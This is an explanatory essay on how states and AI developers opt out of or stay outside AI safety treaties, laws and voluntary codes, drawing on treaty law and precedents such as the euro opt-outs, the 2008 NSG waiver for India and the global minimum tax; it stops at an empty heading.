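# Opt-outs and non-participation in AI safety regimes

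## Who is bound by a rule, and the ways to stand outside it

An AI safety regime is a set of common rules for developing or using artificial intelligence, together with some way of applying them. It may be a treaty between states, a law, or a voluntary code that companies sign. No such regime covers everyone. Some states never join and some developers never sign, while others join on condition that part of the rules will not apply to them. An opt-out is a right, written into the regime, that frees a member from some of its rules. Most states and companies to which the common rules do not apply have no written exemption. They have stayed away, or they fall outside the categories the rules cover. The consequences of staying away depend a good deal on the kind of regime, because treaties, laws and codes bind in different ways.

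### Treaties, laws and codes

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A state that has agreed to be bound by a treaty in force is a party, and every other state is a non-party. Legal writers generally regard the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* as the first binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius. Treaties on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities, are so far only proposals from campaigners. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* reports that protesters in San Francisco called in November 2026 for a ban agreed between the United States and China and modelled on the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026)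 also urges governments to prohibit the technology. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so a treaty that includes the United States looks unlikely for now.

A law binds those within its territory or market whether or not they agree to it. The AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI, applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. In the United States, the most relevant laws are state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A developer can avoid a law only by keeping its activities outside the law's reach, which may mean giving up a market.

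A voluntary code binds a company, if at all, because the company signed it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models) gives developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The White House accord of September 2026, which six technology companies signed with President Trump, is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

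Some voluntary texts have no signatories, and developers choose whether to follow them. In October 2026, for example, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

A voluntary measure can still have legal effect. The same bulletin describes the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, a technical norm on quality management for high-risk AI systems. Using it is optional, but a provider that does so gets a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators start by assuming it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. A company that breaks a public promise may also be liable under general law. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that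 it had misled consumers about the safety of ChatGPT. Those cases do not involve a voluntary code, and the courts have not decided them, but a company that broke a pledge could plausibly face a similar claim.

### The consent rule

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general law of treaties. Under its Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third State", meaning a non-party, without that state's consent. A 1986 convention repeats the rule for treaties that involve international organisations, and a commentary on it, *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), calls the rule a fundamental principle of international law. The UN's International Law Commission, which prepared the text, hardly debated the principle but argued about its consequences and exceptions.

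The exceptions make it easier for a non-party to acquire a right than a duty. Under Article 35, a non-party acquires a duty only if the parties meant to create one and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, the parties must also intend to grant a right, but the non-party's assent is presumed unless there is some sign to the contrary. A state that uses the right must then keep to the conditions attached to it. So a treaty could offer every state access to shared safety research on condition that the state admits inspectors, and a non-party that never asks for the research would not have to admit them.

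Under Article 37, once a non-party has accepted a duty, it and the parties can change or cancel that duty only together, unless they have agreed otherwise. The parties can take back a right without the non-party's consent, unless they intended to require that consent. Anyone who drafts a benefit for non-parties should therefore state whether it is revocable, to avoid a later dispute about what the parties intended.

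A state can have international duties without consenting to a treaty. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty rule to become binding on non-parties as custom, and the UN Security Council can impose duties of its own. These routes are not specific to the treaty a state declined to join, and they don't give its parties a general power to legislate for non-parties.

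### From signature to entry into force

A country that has signed a treaty is usually not yet bound by it, although newspapers often report that it has "joined". The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes the ordinary sequence. A representative signs, which authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to continue. The state then consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty. For a treaty with many members, ratification normally means depositing a formal document with a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to obtain approval at home and pass any legislation it needs. A state that did not sign can often accede later, in a single step with the same legal effect as ratification. Some treaties bind states on signature alone, so the text has to make clear which procedure applies.

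Even after a state ratifies a treaty, the rules do not take effect until enough others have ratified it. Treaties commonly set the number of ratifications required, and some also require that particular states be among them. If a treaty does not set terms for its entry into force, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every negotiating state. If a dozen states negotiated an AI treaty and left these terms out, any one of them could keep it from entering into force.

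The Council of Europe's AI convention shows how long the interval between signing a treaty and being bound by it can last. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatures, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU. The convention technically had no parties then, because a state or organisation becomes a party only when the treaty is in force for it.

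Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided that the wait is not unduly long.

This is much less than a duty to follow the rules. If a treaty required states to declare their large stocks of AI chips and open them to inspection, a signatory that moved its chips abroad to put them permanently beyond inspection would arguably breach Article 18, but one that merely had not yet set up an inspectorate would not. Article 18 also doesn't specify how a state must announce that it no longer intends to become a party, which leaves some doubt about when the duty ends. For instance, a president's general hostility to international regulation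 is not obviously a statement about a particular treaty.

A government can therefore gain from signing and then waiting to ratify. Portfolio reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Signatories earn a reputation for supporting rights-based regulation without making immediate and detailed changes at home. Ratifications are a much better measure of a regime's coverage than signatures.

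### Why a developer is never a party

Only states and organisations created by states take these steps. The United Nations guide defines a treaty as a binding written instrument under international law, concluded by states or by international organisations with the power to make treaties. The EU could ratify the AI convention because it has that power, which no company has, whatever its size. States sometimes call their treaties "accords", but using that title does not make a document a treaty. The White House accord is a set of promises by companies, and it would not become a treaty if more companies signed it.

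A treaty reaches a developer through states, starting with its home state, where the developer is established and whose law governs it first. The treaty binds the home state, which must then bind the developer through its own law.

Suppose a treaty forbids training very large AI models without a licence. Norland has ratified it, Sudland has not, and each country has one laboratory. Norland passes a law that requires its laboratory to get a licence. Without that law, the laboratory could have trained its model without breaking any rule that applied to it, but Norland would have been in breach of the treaty, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention would have barred it from using its own law as an excuse. The laboratory in Sudland can train the same model without a licence, and neither it nor Sudland breaks any law. If it wants to sell the model in Norland, however, Norland can require a licence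 as a condition of sale. Norland could do this even without a treaty, because it has authority over its own market.

Some constitutions give ratified treaties direct force in domestic courts. Even then, a treaty rule applies to a company only through the constitution, and many treaty provisions are too general for a court to apply to a private firm.

The AI convention works the same way. Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe text, each party applies the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and must declare how it will do so. The EU's declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, names the AI Act as the means. The proposed EU decision on joining, published by EU Monitor, would have the Union implement the convention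 exclusively through the Act and other EU law. A developer that sells in Europe will therefore find its duties in the Act. If the Act leaves something out, the convention does not itself place that duty on the developer, though the EU may have failed to meet its own obligations.

### Five ways to stand outside

A state or company can avoid being bound by a rule by never joining the regime, joining with an opt-out, falling outside the rule's scope, or leaving. It can also ignore a rule that still binds it.

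The simplest way to stay outside a regime is never to join it. A state can decline to sign a treaty, or sign it and never ratify, and a company can decline to sign a code. Neither needs permission or has to give a reason. For a developer facing a law, the nearest equivalent is never to enter the territory or market where the law applies.

Joining with an opt-out takes more preparation. Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention, a state can consent to only part of a treaty if the treaty permits this or the other contracting states agree. Separate rules govern reservations, which are statements that exclude or change some provisions for the state that makes them. Similarly, under Article 44, a right to withdraw applies to the whole treaty unless the parties have arranged otherwise. Without an opt-out clause or an available reservation, a government that objects to a single provision may have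 to accept the whole treaty or stay out.

An actor can also fall outside a rule's scope without deciding to. The AI convention covers only activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Statutes often set a threshold, such as the size of a model or the revenue of its developer. A small developer below the threshold has not opted out, because it was never subject to the rule, though it may look much like a developer that was exempted. It can become subject to the rule as soon as it grows past the threshold.

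Withdrawal ends duties that a state has already accepted. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on at least twelve months' notice. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that an attempt to withdraw in breach of the applicable conditions has no effect, so a state that stops performing remains a party and may be violating its obligations. In 1997, North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could withdraw from the Covenant, and the UN Secretary-General said that North Korea would need the consent of all the other parties.

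A state that ignores a treaty is still a party to it, and a company that ignores a statute is still subject to it. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, records that some commentators nevertheless regard non-compliance as a safety valve, which lets a government escape an unbearable duty without destroying the treaty. But under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, the other parties can respond to a material breach, such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, by agreeing unanimously to suspend or end the treaty. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, any one of the others can suspend its own performance without the agreement of the rest. Breaching a treaty that restrained a race to build more powerful AI would probably have that effect, so one party's cheating could allow all the others to suspend their obligations.

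## Telling a formal exemption from informal non-participation

Suppose Norland and Westland, both parties to an AI treaty, keep inspectors out of their military data centres. Norland relies on an article that exempts military sites, while Westland has stopped answering the inspectors' letters. Both countries have zero inspections, but only Westland is breaking the treaty. Norland has a formal exemption, which is written permission not to follow a rule. Westland's conduct is informal non-participation, which means staying outside a regime, or not taking part in it, without such permission.

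### Formal tools and informal practices

Helfer classifies the ways states loosen their treaty commitments as formal or informal. Negotiators write the formal tools into the treaty, usually among its last articles. A state can make a reservation or a declaration when it joins, invoke an escape clause to suspend a duty during an emergency, or withdraw. The informal practices have no basis in the text. A state may interpret an ambiguous term in its own favour, withhold money, stay away from the treaty's activities or not comply. Helfer also separates what one state does alone from what the parties do together, such as formally amending a treaty or informally ceasing to apply it.

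Under an AI treaty that required a licence for every "frontier" model, a government that wanted to exempt its national laboratory could file a reservation. It could also join without one and then decide that the laboratory's model was not a frontier model. The other parties would know about the reservation from the start, but might not learn of the decision for years.

Governments sometimes use an informal practice because the formal tool is too burdensome. GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, had an escape clause for members whose producers suffered serious injury from unforeseen imports. Members invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but each time they had to offer compensation or face retaliation. Helfer notes that "gray area" measures, in which one member persuaded another to limit its exports "voluntarily", were often more widespread. The need to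 compensate or face retaliation probably explains part of this. If an AI treaty makes its formal exemptions burdensome to use, its drafters should expect some governments to look for unofficial alternatives.

Edward Swaine, another legal scholar, raised doubts about such typologies in *IL/IR Symposium*. He observed that scholars are inconsistent about whether non-compliance counts as a form of flexibility. He also found the line between unilateral and collective tools unsatisfying, since one powerful state can capture a collective procedure. For AI regimes, Helfer's typology has a further limit because it covers only states that have joined. He uses "nonparticipation" to mean a party's absence from treaty activities, so his table has no place for companies or for states that never ratified.

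A narrower definition makes formal exemptions easier to identify. In *Opting out from European Union legislation*, Duttle, Holzinger and colleagues (2017) counted only provisions that formally exempt at least one member state from a rule valid for all the others, and excluded differences in compliance. They found such exemptions in 752 of 4,456 new EU legal acts from 1958 to 2012, or 17 per cent. Nobody could compile a similar count of informal non-participation, because it leaves no text to search for.

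### Five questions

Five questions will classify most cases, including those of states and companies that never joined:

1. Is there a text that permits the actor not to follow the rule?
2. Who granted the permission?
3. Which duties remain?
4. Who can end the arrangement?
5. What happens to it when the common rules change?

A written exemption gives a party a legal defence, since it can't breach a rule from which it is exempt. A party without an exemption is in breach as soon as it stops meeting its obligations, whereas a non-party needs no permission. Politically, the exempt party can cite the text when others complain, and the others can use it to hold that party to the exemption's limits or to ask for the same terms.

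An exemption has legal force only if it comes from someone with authority over the rule. A government can't exempt its own laboratory from another country's licensing law. The grantor need not decide each case separately. Duttle and colleagues found that a further 17 per cent of new EU acts contained a potential exemption, which a member state could usually activate by notifying the European Commission. Whoever grants an exemption also shares political responsibility for how the recipient uses it.

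An exempt party keeps every duty that its exemption does not lift, which may include filing reports, paying fees and allowing inspections of its other sites. Non-parties, and companies that have signed no code, have only the duties that other law places on them. These remaining duties determine how much the other members can still find out and demand.

An exemption that only the beneficiary can end gives it a secure position and leaves the other members little leverage. If the other members can revoke the exemption, the beneficiary has a reason to respect the conditions but may hesitate to make plans that depend on it. Informal non-participation offers no such security, since it lasts only until the outsider decides to take part or the others stop tolerating its absence.

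A formal exemption can stop working if its drafters didn't anticipate a change to the common rules. Suppose a treaty requires a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and exempts medical research models from "the computing threshold". Five years later, the parties replace the threshold with a test of dangerous capabilities. The exemption may not cover the new test. A state outside the treaty avoids this problem, but it has no vote on the new rules.

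### Denmark and Sweden outside the euro

Neither Denmark nor Sweden uses the euro, although both belong to the European Union. Under the EU treaties, every member is expected to adopt the currency once it meets certain economic and legal conditions. Denmark obtained a protocol exempting it during negotiations on the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set out the plan for the single currency. It had a strong bargaining position because the treaty needed every member's consent. As Duttle and colleagues explain, an opt-out lets a reluctant government keep its preferred level of integration without vetoing the majority's plans. Sweden joined the EU in 1995, after the treaty had come into force, and its terms of entry included no such exemption.

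| Question | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a text? | Yes, a protocol with the same legal rank as the treaties | The treaties give it a "derogation", which postpones the euro until it meets the conditions. No text lets it refuse. |
| Who granted the permission? | All the member states | Nobody granted a right to stay out. The derogation covers any member that does not yet qualify. |
| Which duties remain? | General EU economic rules, with no duty to adopt the euro | Much the same rules, with the commitment to adopt the euro still in place |
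| Who can end the arrangement? | Only Denmark can start the procedure | The Council of the EU can end the derogation once Sweden meets the conditions |
| What if the common rules change? | Nobody can amend the protocol without Denmark's consent | Sweden can veto treaty changes, but EU institutions could enforce the existing rules more strictly |

Sweden stays out of the euro by not meeting one entry condition. A country must normally keep its currency in the EU's exchange-rate mechanism, which limits its movements against the euro, for two years before adopting the euro, and Sweden has never joined the mechanism. About 56 per cent of Swedish voters rejected the euro in a referendum in September 2003, but the vote had no force in EU law. Swedish governments have relied on a 1997 resolution in which EU leaders described membership of the mechanism as voluntary, though the resolution added that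 countries in Sweden's position could be expected to join. The Commission has not taken Sweden to court. In Helfer's terms, Sweden relies on a favourable interpretation that the other members tolerate.

In practice, Denmark and Sweden have almost the same rights and duties, partly because the Danish protocol applies the rules on derogations to Denmark. But the Commission and the European Central Bank examine Sweden's progress towards the euro at least every two years and report that it does not qualify, whereas they would examine Denmark only if Denmark asked. Denmark has kept its krone in the exchange-rate mechanism since 1999, so it meets a condition for adopting the euro that Sweden avoids by staying out of the mechanism.

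An AI treaty could create a similar gap by accident. If it required each party to admit foreign inspectors "once it has established a national AI authority" but set no deadline, any party could postpone inspection indefinitely by not establishing one. A duty that depends on a step the party controls in effect gives that party an opt-out.

### India and the nuclear suppliers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states with nuclear weapons and bars every other party from having them. India rejected those terms and never signed, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device. Because India was not a party, the test did not breach the treaty. The countries that sold nuclear technology responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports. The group's guidelines later required customers other than the five recognised states to accept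 comprehensive safeguards, meaning international inspection of all their nuclear material. India could not accept this because it had a weapons programme, so the main suppliers largely refused to trade with it.

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted the requirement for India. It worked from a US draft and adopted the decision by consensus, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The waiver released the suppliers from their own guideline. India needed no release from the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty had never bound it.

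The Nuclear Suppliers Group's (2008) decision recorded India's promises to adhere to the group's export guidelines, continue its unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests, and work towards a treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons. "Based on" these and other commitments, the group allowed its members to sell controlled items to India's civil nuclear programme, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards. India's military facilities remained uninspected.

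India gained access to foreign reactors, fuel and technology, as well as considerable standing. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008) welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" and called the decision a recognition of the country's non-proliferation record.

The suppliers kept fairly weak control over the arrangement. The waiver made no direct reference to future Indian nuclear tests, according to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008), though members had to report their transfers to India at each plenary meeting. The waiver permitted sales but didn't require them, so any government could stop its own. Revoking it for everyone would be harder because the group works by consensus, and a country with valuable Indian contracts could presumably block the move. The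 group can still change its other guidelines, as it did in 2011 when it limited transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Indian officials complained that this took back part of what the waiver had given them.

Critics attacked the waiver at once. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" and denied that it brought India into the mainstream. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2008), a pacifist organisation, objected to American pressure on six governments that had opposed the deal and claimed that the waiver violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The alleged violation is debatable, since the treaty's text requires safeguards on the items that its parties export. The demand for safeguards on everything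 else came from the group's guidelines and a political decision by the treaty's parties in 1995. The critics' point about fairness is stronger, because most countries had given up nuclear weapons partly in exchange for access to civil technology, and India got much of that access while keeping its weapons.

### The United States and the global minimum tax

The global minimum tax is meant to ensure that large multinational groups pay at least 15 per cent on their profits in each country where they operate. Governments agreed on it in 2021 in the Inclusive Framework, a forum that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs with the G20. No member has to adopt the tax, but under the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), every member accepts that the others may apply it, so staying out does not by itself protect a country's companies.

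A US group might have a subsidiary that earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. Leaving aside some deductions, the group owes a further 10 per cent, or $10 million, to reach the 15 per cent minimum. The low-tax country can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the income inclusion rule. The United States has not adopted that rule, so other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

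The side-by-side arrangement of January 2026 removed most of this exposure. The Group of Seven large economies had proposed it in June 2025 to exempt multinationals with US parents, as Thomson Reuters' *What the OECD side-by-side deal means for US multinationals* explains. At the time, the US Congress was considering a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule, but dropped the plan when the Group of Seven reached its understanding. All 147 members of the Inclusive Framework then agreed to the wider package, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026).

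A group can now elect to have its top-up tax set at zero under both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule if its parent is in a country with a qualifying tax system. In the example, the other countries can no longer collect the $10 million. The low-tax country can still collect the money if it has a domestic top-up tax, because the arrangement leaves those taxes in place.

The eligibility rules name no country. A qualifying system must have:

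- a corporate tax rate of at least 20 per cent;
- a domestic minimum tax of at least 15 per cent, covering a substantial share of large groups' income;
- a broad tax on the foreign income of resident companies;
- no material risk that large groups based there will pay less than 15 per cent overall, on either their domestic or their foreign profits; and
- a credit for the domestic top-up taxes that those groups pay abroad.

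The country must also have enacted its system before 2026, unless it applies for a later assessment in 2027 or 2028. In January 2026 the United States was the only country on the list, according to KPMG's *European Commission publishes notice in support of Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* (2026).

A listed country must notify the Inclusive Framework within three months if it materially changes its system, for example by cutting its tax rate. It does not lose its status automatically. Under the OECD text, the members will "consider the best path forward". They have also promised to complete a review of the whole arrangement by 2029 and to act on any substantial risk to fair competition, but they have not specified how.

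The EU could apply the deal quickly because its minimum-tax law already provided for such changes. Under Article 32 of its directive, top-up tax falls to zero when a group meets an international set of conditions to which all member states have consented. Cyprus, the only member state outside the Inclusive Framework, consented on 8 January, and the Commission published its notice four days later. As KPMG points out, the EU did not have to amend the directive, although some member states may need to change their national laws. Legislators could use the same device in an AI statute to let later international exemptions take effect, but they would give up some control over what those exemptions contain.

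### Is a visible exception better than an unofficial one?

Supporters of formal exemptions argue that an outsider with written terms is easier to watch and has accepted some conditions. Some arrangements support this: India's suppliers report their sales to each other, and the United States must disclose important changes to its tax system. But how much other states can see depends on which duties the exemption leaves in place. Sweden, which has no opt-out, undergoes a regular examination that Denmark avoids because of its opt-out. If an AI treaty exempted a state from both licensing and reporting, the other parties would know less about that state than if it had been slow to comply.

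The conditions may also add little to what the outsider was already doing. India promised to continue a moratorium it had observed since 1998. The FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for tax reform, says the tax criteria, though they look general, were designed "to precisely mirror the U.S. status quo" and so make US policy an alternative floor for the minimum tax. Such conditions can still be useful if they discourage backsliding, but they would do so more reliably if a breach had a definite consequence.

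The argument against a formal exemption is that it makes the exception respectable and rewards the state that held out. How much this matters depends on what the outsider would have done otherwise. India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for forty years, and joining would have meant giving up its weapons, so continued refusal by the suppliers was unlikely to make it join. The main harm was the example the exemption set for others, and Pakistan then asked for similar treatment. The tax case seems worse. The undertaxed profits rule was meant to make staying out expensive, but the members waived it for the one large economy whose companies most needed the pressure. However, Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes a renewed commitment to the priority of domestic top-up taxes as the "quid pro quo" for the waiver.

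Exceptions can also spread within a regime. Five EU states have postponed two of the minimum tax's rules under an option for countries with few large parent companies. The Commission plans to assess the effects of the side-by-side arrangement, and KPMG mentions reports that the Commission may consider extending that option. The American exemption gives those states a new argument for more time, though this does not prove that the exemption caused the pressure for it.

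Helfer reports on a study of which states officially suspended some of their human-rights duties during emergencies between 1976 and 2007. Stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to do so, and they generally disclosed which rights they had suspended and for how long. Governments that faced little scrutiny at home had less need for a legal justification. If AI treaties follow the same pattern, most governments on the register of exemptions will be ones that were already fairly open about their laboratories, and the parties will need inspections or intelligence to learn about the others.

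## Deciding whether to allow opt-outs at all

The drafters of an AI treaty would like many states to join, strict rules, and the same rules for everyone. Governments disagree about how far to restrict AI, so the drafters will probably have to give up one of these aims:

- Strict and uniform rules will keep reluctant states away.
- Uniform rules that every state can accept will be weak, because the most reluctant government in effect sets the standard.
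- Strict rules can attract many members if reluctant states may opt out of some of them, but then the rules are no longer uniform.

Much of the research on treaties describes a trade-off between depth (how much a treaty demands) and participation. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* associates this trade-off with the "enforcement school", scholars who doubt that states will comply with demanding treaties without strong enforcement. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the idea too simple because depth has several dimensions, such as how specific the duties are and how the treaty monitors them. They found that monitoring and enforcement provisions did not appear to deter countries from joining, while provisions for assistance were associated with wider membership.

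Before offering a state an opt-out from inspections, drafters should find out whether inspections are what it objects to. Technical help might be a smaller concession that persuades the state to join, though probably not if it expects a military advantage from AI.

### The case for opt-outs

A government joining a treaty can't know how burdensome its duties will become. Helfer compares flexible clauses to insurance policies, because they let a state adjust its commitments if the treaty turns out badly. More states will join on those terms. The other states can also agree on stricter rules, since they no longer have to write every article for the most cautious government. If a duty later proves too burdensome, a state can use its opt-out instead of breaking the treaty.

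An exemption can be as narrow as a single article of a treaty, as the Convention on the Rights of the Child shows. Several Islamic states do not permit adoption and instead use *kafala*, under which a child can live permanently with a family but does not take its name or inherit from it. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) reports that fifteen states had made reservations to the convention's article on adoption by December 2012. The United Arab Emirates, for example, excluded that article and remained a party to the treaty. Similarly, a state with strong constitutional protection for speech could join an AI treaty but exclude an article that requires labels on AI-generated political messages.

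Refusing all opt-outs does not guarantee a strict common rule, because negotiators can hide a disagreement in vague language. When members of the Organization of American States negotiated a human-rights convention, 12 of the 23 permitted abortion in certain cases. The final text protects the right to life "in general, from the moment of conception". Koremenos and Hong explain that the negotiators added "in general" so that every government could defend the text at home. Negotiators of an AI treaty could hide a similar disagreement by requiring "appropriate" safeguards for powerful models, whereas an opt-out would at least make the disagreement visible.

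### The case against

A member may use an opt-out simply because compliance has become inconvenient. Helfer points out that even states that want to cooperate have less reason to spend money on complying if they expect their partners to shirk or leave. For instance, Norland might postpone building an inspectorate if it thought Sudland would opt out the following year.

Clauses that let a state suspend its duties in an emergency are also risky because they let states depart from the rules just when compliance matters most. A government would be most tempted to suspend a limit on AI training when it believed that a rival was about to overtake it. One study that Helfer describes found that autocratic governments violated more civil and political rights during declared emergencies, including rights that the treaties do not allow them to suspend, but found no such increase among democracies. The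 emergencies themselves may account for part of the difference, but the clauses did little to restrain the governments that most needed restraint.

The ordinary law of reservations gives the other parties some protection, because a reservation works in both directions. If Sudland excludes a duty to share reports of AI incidents, Norland need not share its own reports with Sudland. But reciprocity doesn't help when the other parties gain nothing from the same freedom. A state that respects religious liberty doesn't want to stop just because another state has made a reservation. Reciprocity also doesn't work for a limit on training, because Norland can't exceed the limit towards Sudland while observing it towards everyone else.

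Helfer concludes that a flexibility clause should be neither too easy nor too hard to use. If it is too easy, members will abuse it and cooperation will break down. If it is too hard, states may refuse to join, or may violate the treaty when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

Trade law offers two ways to discourage unnecessary opt-outs. At first, a government that used GATT's escape clause had to compensate its trading partners or face retaliation, but these measures came to play a trivial role. Members increasingly relied on requiring the government to prove that specific conditions justified a new trade barrier. Other members could challenge the barrier before the World Trade Organization, as they did when the United States imposed emergency steel tariffs in 2002. An AI treaty could likewise require a government to prove to an independent panel that it needs an exemption. This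 would work only if the government could disclose enough evidence, which is doubtful for a secret military project.

Drafters also have to consider how else states can get out of the treaty. Special opt-outs are less necessary if the treaty lasts only three years or if members can easily leave it. Combining a generous opt-out with an easy right of withdrawal would give reluctant states more protection than they need.

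### How often states make reservations

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has measured how often treaties carry reservations. In *(Im)precision and reservations* (2016), a chapter of her book on treaty design, she reports that 32 per cent of human-rights agreements had reservations when they entered into force, compared with 1 per cent of economic agreements. The earlier paper by Koremenos and Hong gives the numbers behind these percentages:

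| Subject | Agreements in sample | With reservations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 41 | 13 | 32% |
| Security | 47 | 6 | 13% |
| Environment | 43 | 1 | 2% |
| Economics | 103 | 1 | 1% |
| Total | 234 | 21 | 9% |

The agreements are a random sample from the UN's published collection of treaties. "Economics" has a narrow meaning here. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), which describes an earlier stage of the project, lists four economic headings: monetary matters, investment, finance and agricultural commodities.

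The figures count agreements to which at least one state made a reservation at the outset. They exclude reservations about overseas territories or the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and those made by later members. They do not measure how many treaties allow reservations, so the 1 per cent figure does not mean that 99 per cent of economic agreements forbid them.

Reservations were probably of little use in many of the agreements. *The COIL sample* (2016), another chapter of Koremenos's book, confirms that the data include both bilateral and multilateral treaties, and Helfer notes that most treaties in a similar random sample were bilateral. A government negotiating with only one other state can ask it to change a clause, whereas in a treaty with 150 members, a reservation is often the only practical way to get different terms.

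The statistical analysis partly supports this explanation. Agreements with more original parties were more likely to have reservations. After Koremenos and Hong controlled for the number of parties, the members' level of democracy and a few other features, human-rights agreements no longer differed significantly from security agreements. When they also controlled for the type of problem each treaty addressed, the difference almost disappeared. Economic agreements still had fewer reservations, however. These estimates are rough because the whole sample has only 21 cases.

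Koremenos disagrees with critics who regard the reservations as evidence that human-rights treaties are empty promises. She and Hong point out that states later withdrew reservations to more than half of the 13 human-rights agreements. A government that wanted only an excuse for non-compliance would have little reason to do this, except perhaps for the good publicity. Withdrawals were much rarer where a reservation protected a constitutional principle. States had withdrawn only one of 37 reservations to the convention on racial discrimination, whose article against racist propaganda conflicts with free-speech guarantees in several countries.

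The figures suggest that an AI treaty with a large and varied membership will draw requests for special terms. They can't show whether granting those requests makes a treaty stricter or more effective, which would require a comparison with similar treaties that refused them.

### Two treaties that forbid reservations

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows no reservations (Article 18; FCDO, 1990). The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans chemical weapons and requires states to destroy their stocks, is slightly less strict. States can't make reservations to its articles, but they can make reservations to its technical annexes if these are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article XXII Reservations*).

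Neither clause gives a reason for the ban, but the likely reasons are easy to infer. Ozone-depleting gases damage the ozone layer wherever factories release them. If one country had excluded a profitable chemical from its commitments, production could have moved there, and the other countries would have borne the cost of giving up the chemical while losing much of the benefit. Similarly, a state has little reason to destroy its chemical weapons if a rival can join the treaty and lawfully keep its own.

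Both treaties allow some flexibility in other ways. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. All the negotiating states agreed to this delay, and it applied to a defined group, so no government could write its own exception. A state that joined late immediately had to meet the obligations that already applied to the original parties, subject to the special terms for developing countries, so it could not get an easier schedule by waiting.

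Governments sometimes attach declarations to treaties that ban reservations. When China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, it made a declaration, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database (Verdragenbank), that members must not abuse "challenge inspections", which one member can request at another's sites. A declaration like this puts a government's concerns on record without exempting it from its treaty obligations. A statement that tries to change the treaty's legal effect counts as a reservation, whatever the government calls it, and the ban applies.

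A treaty can ban reservations and still attract nearly every state. Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties. But the bans may not have helped membership, because both treaties also gave states reasons to join, including restrictions on trade with non-parties. An AI treaty that banned reservations without offering such incentives would probably attract fewer members.

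### An example with ten developers

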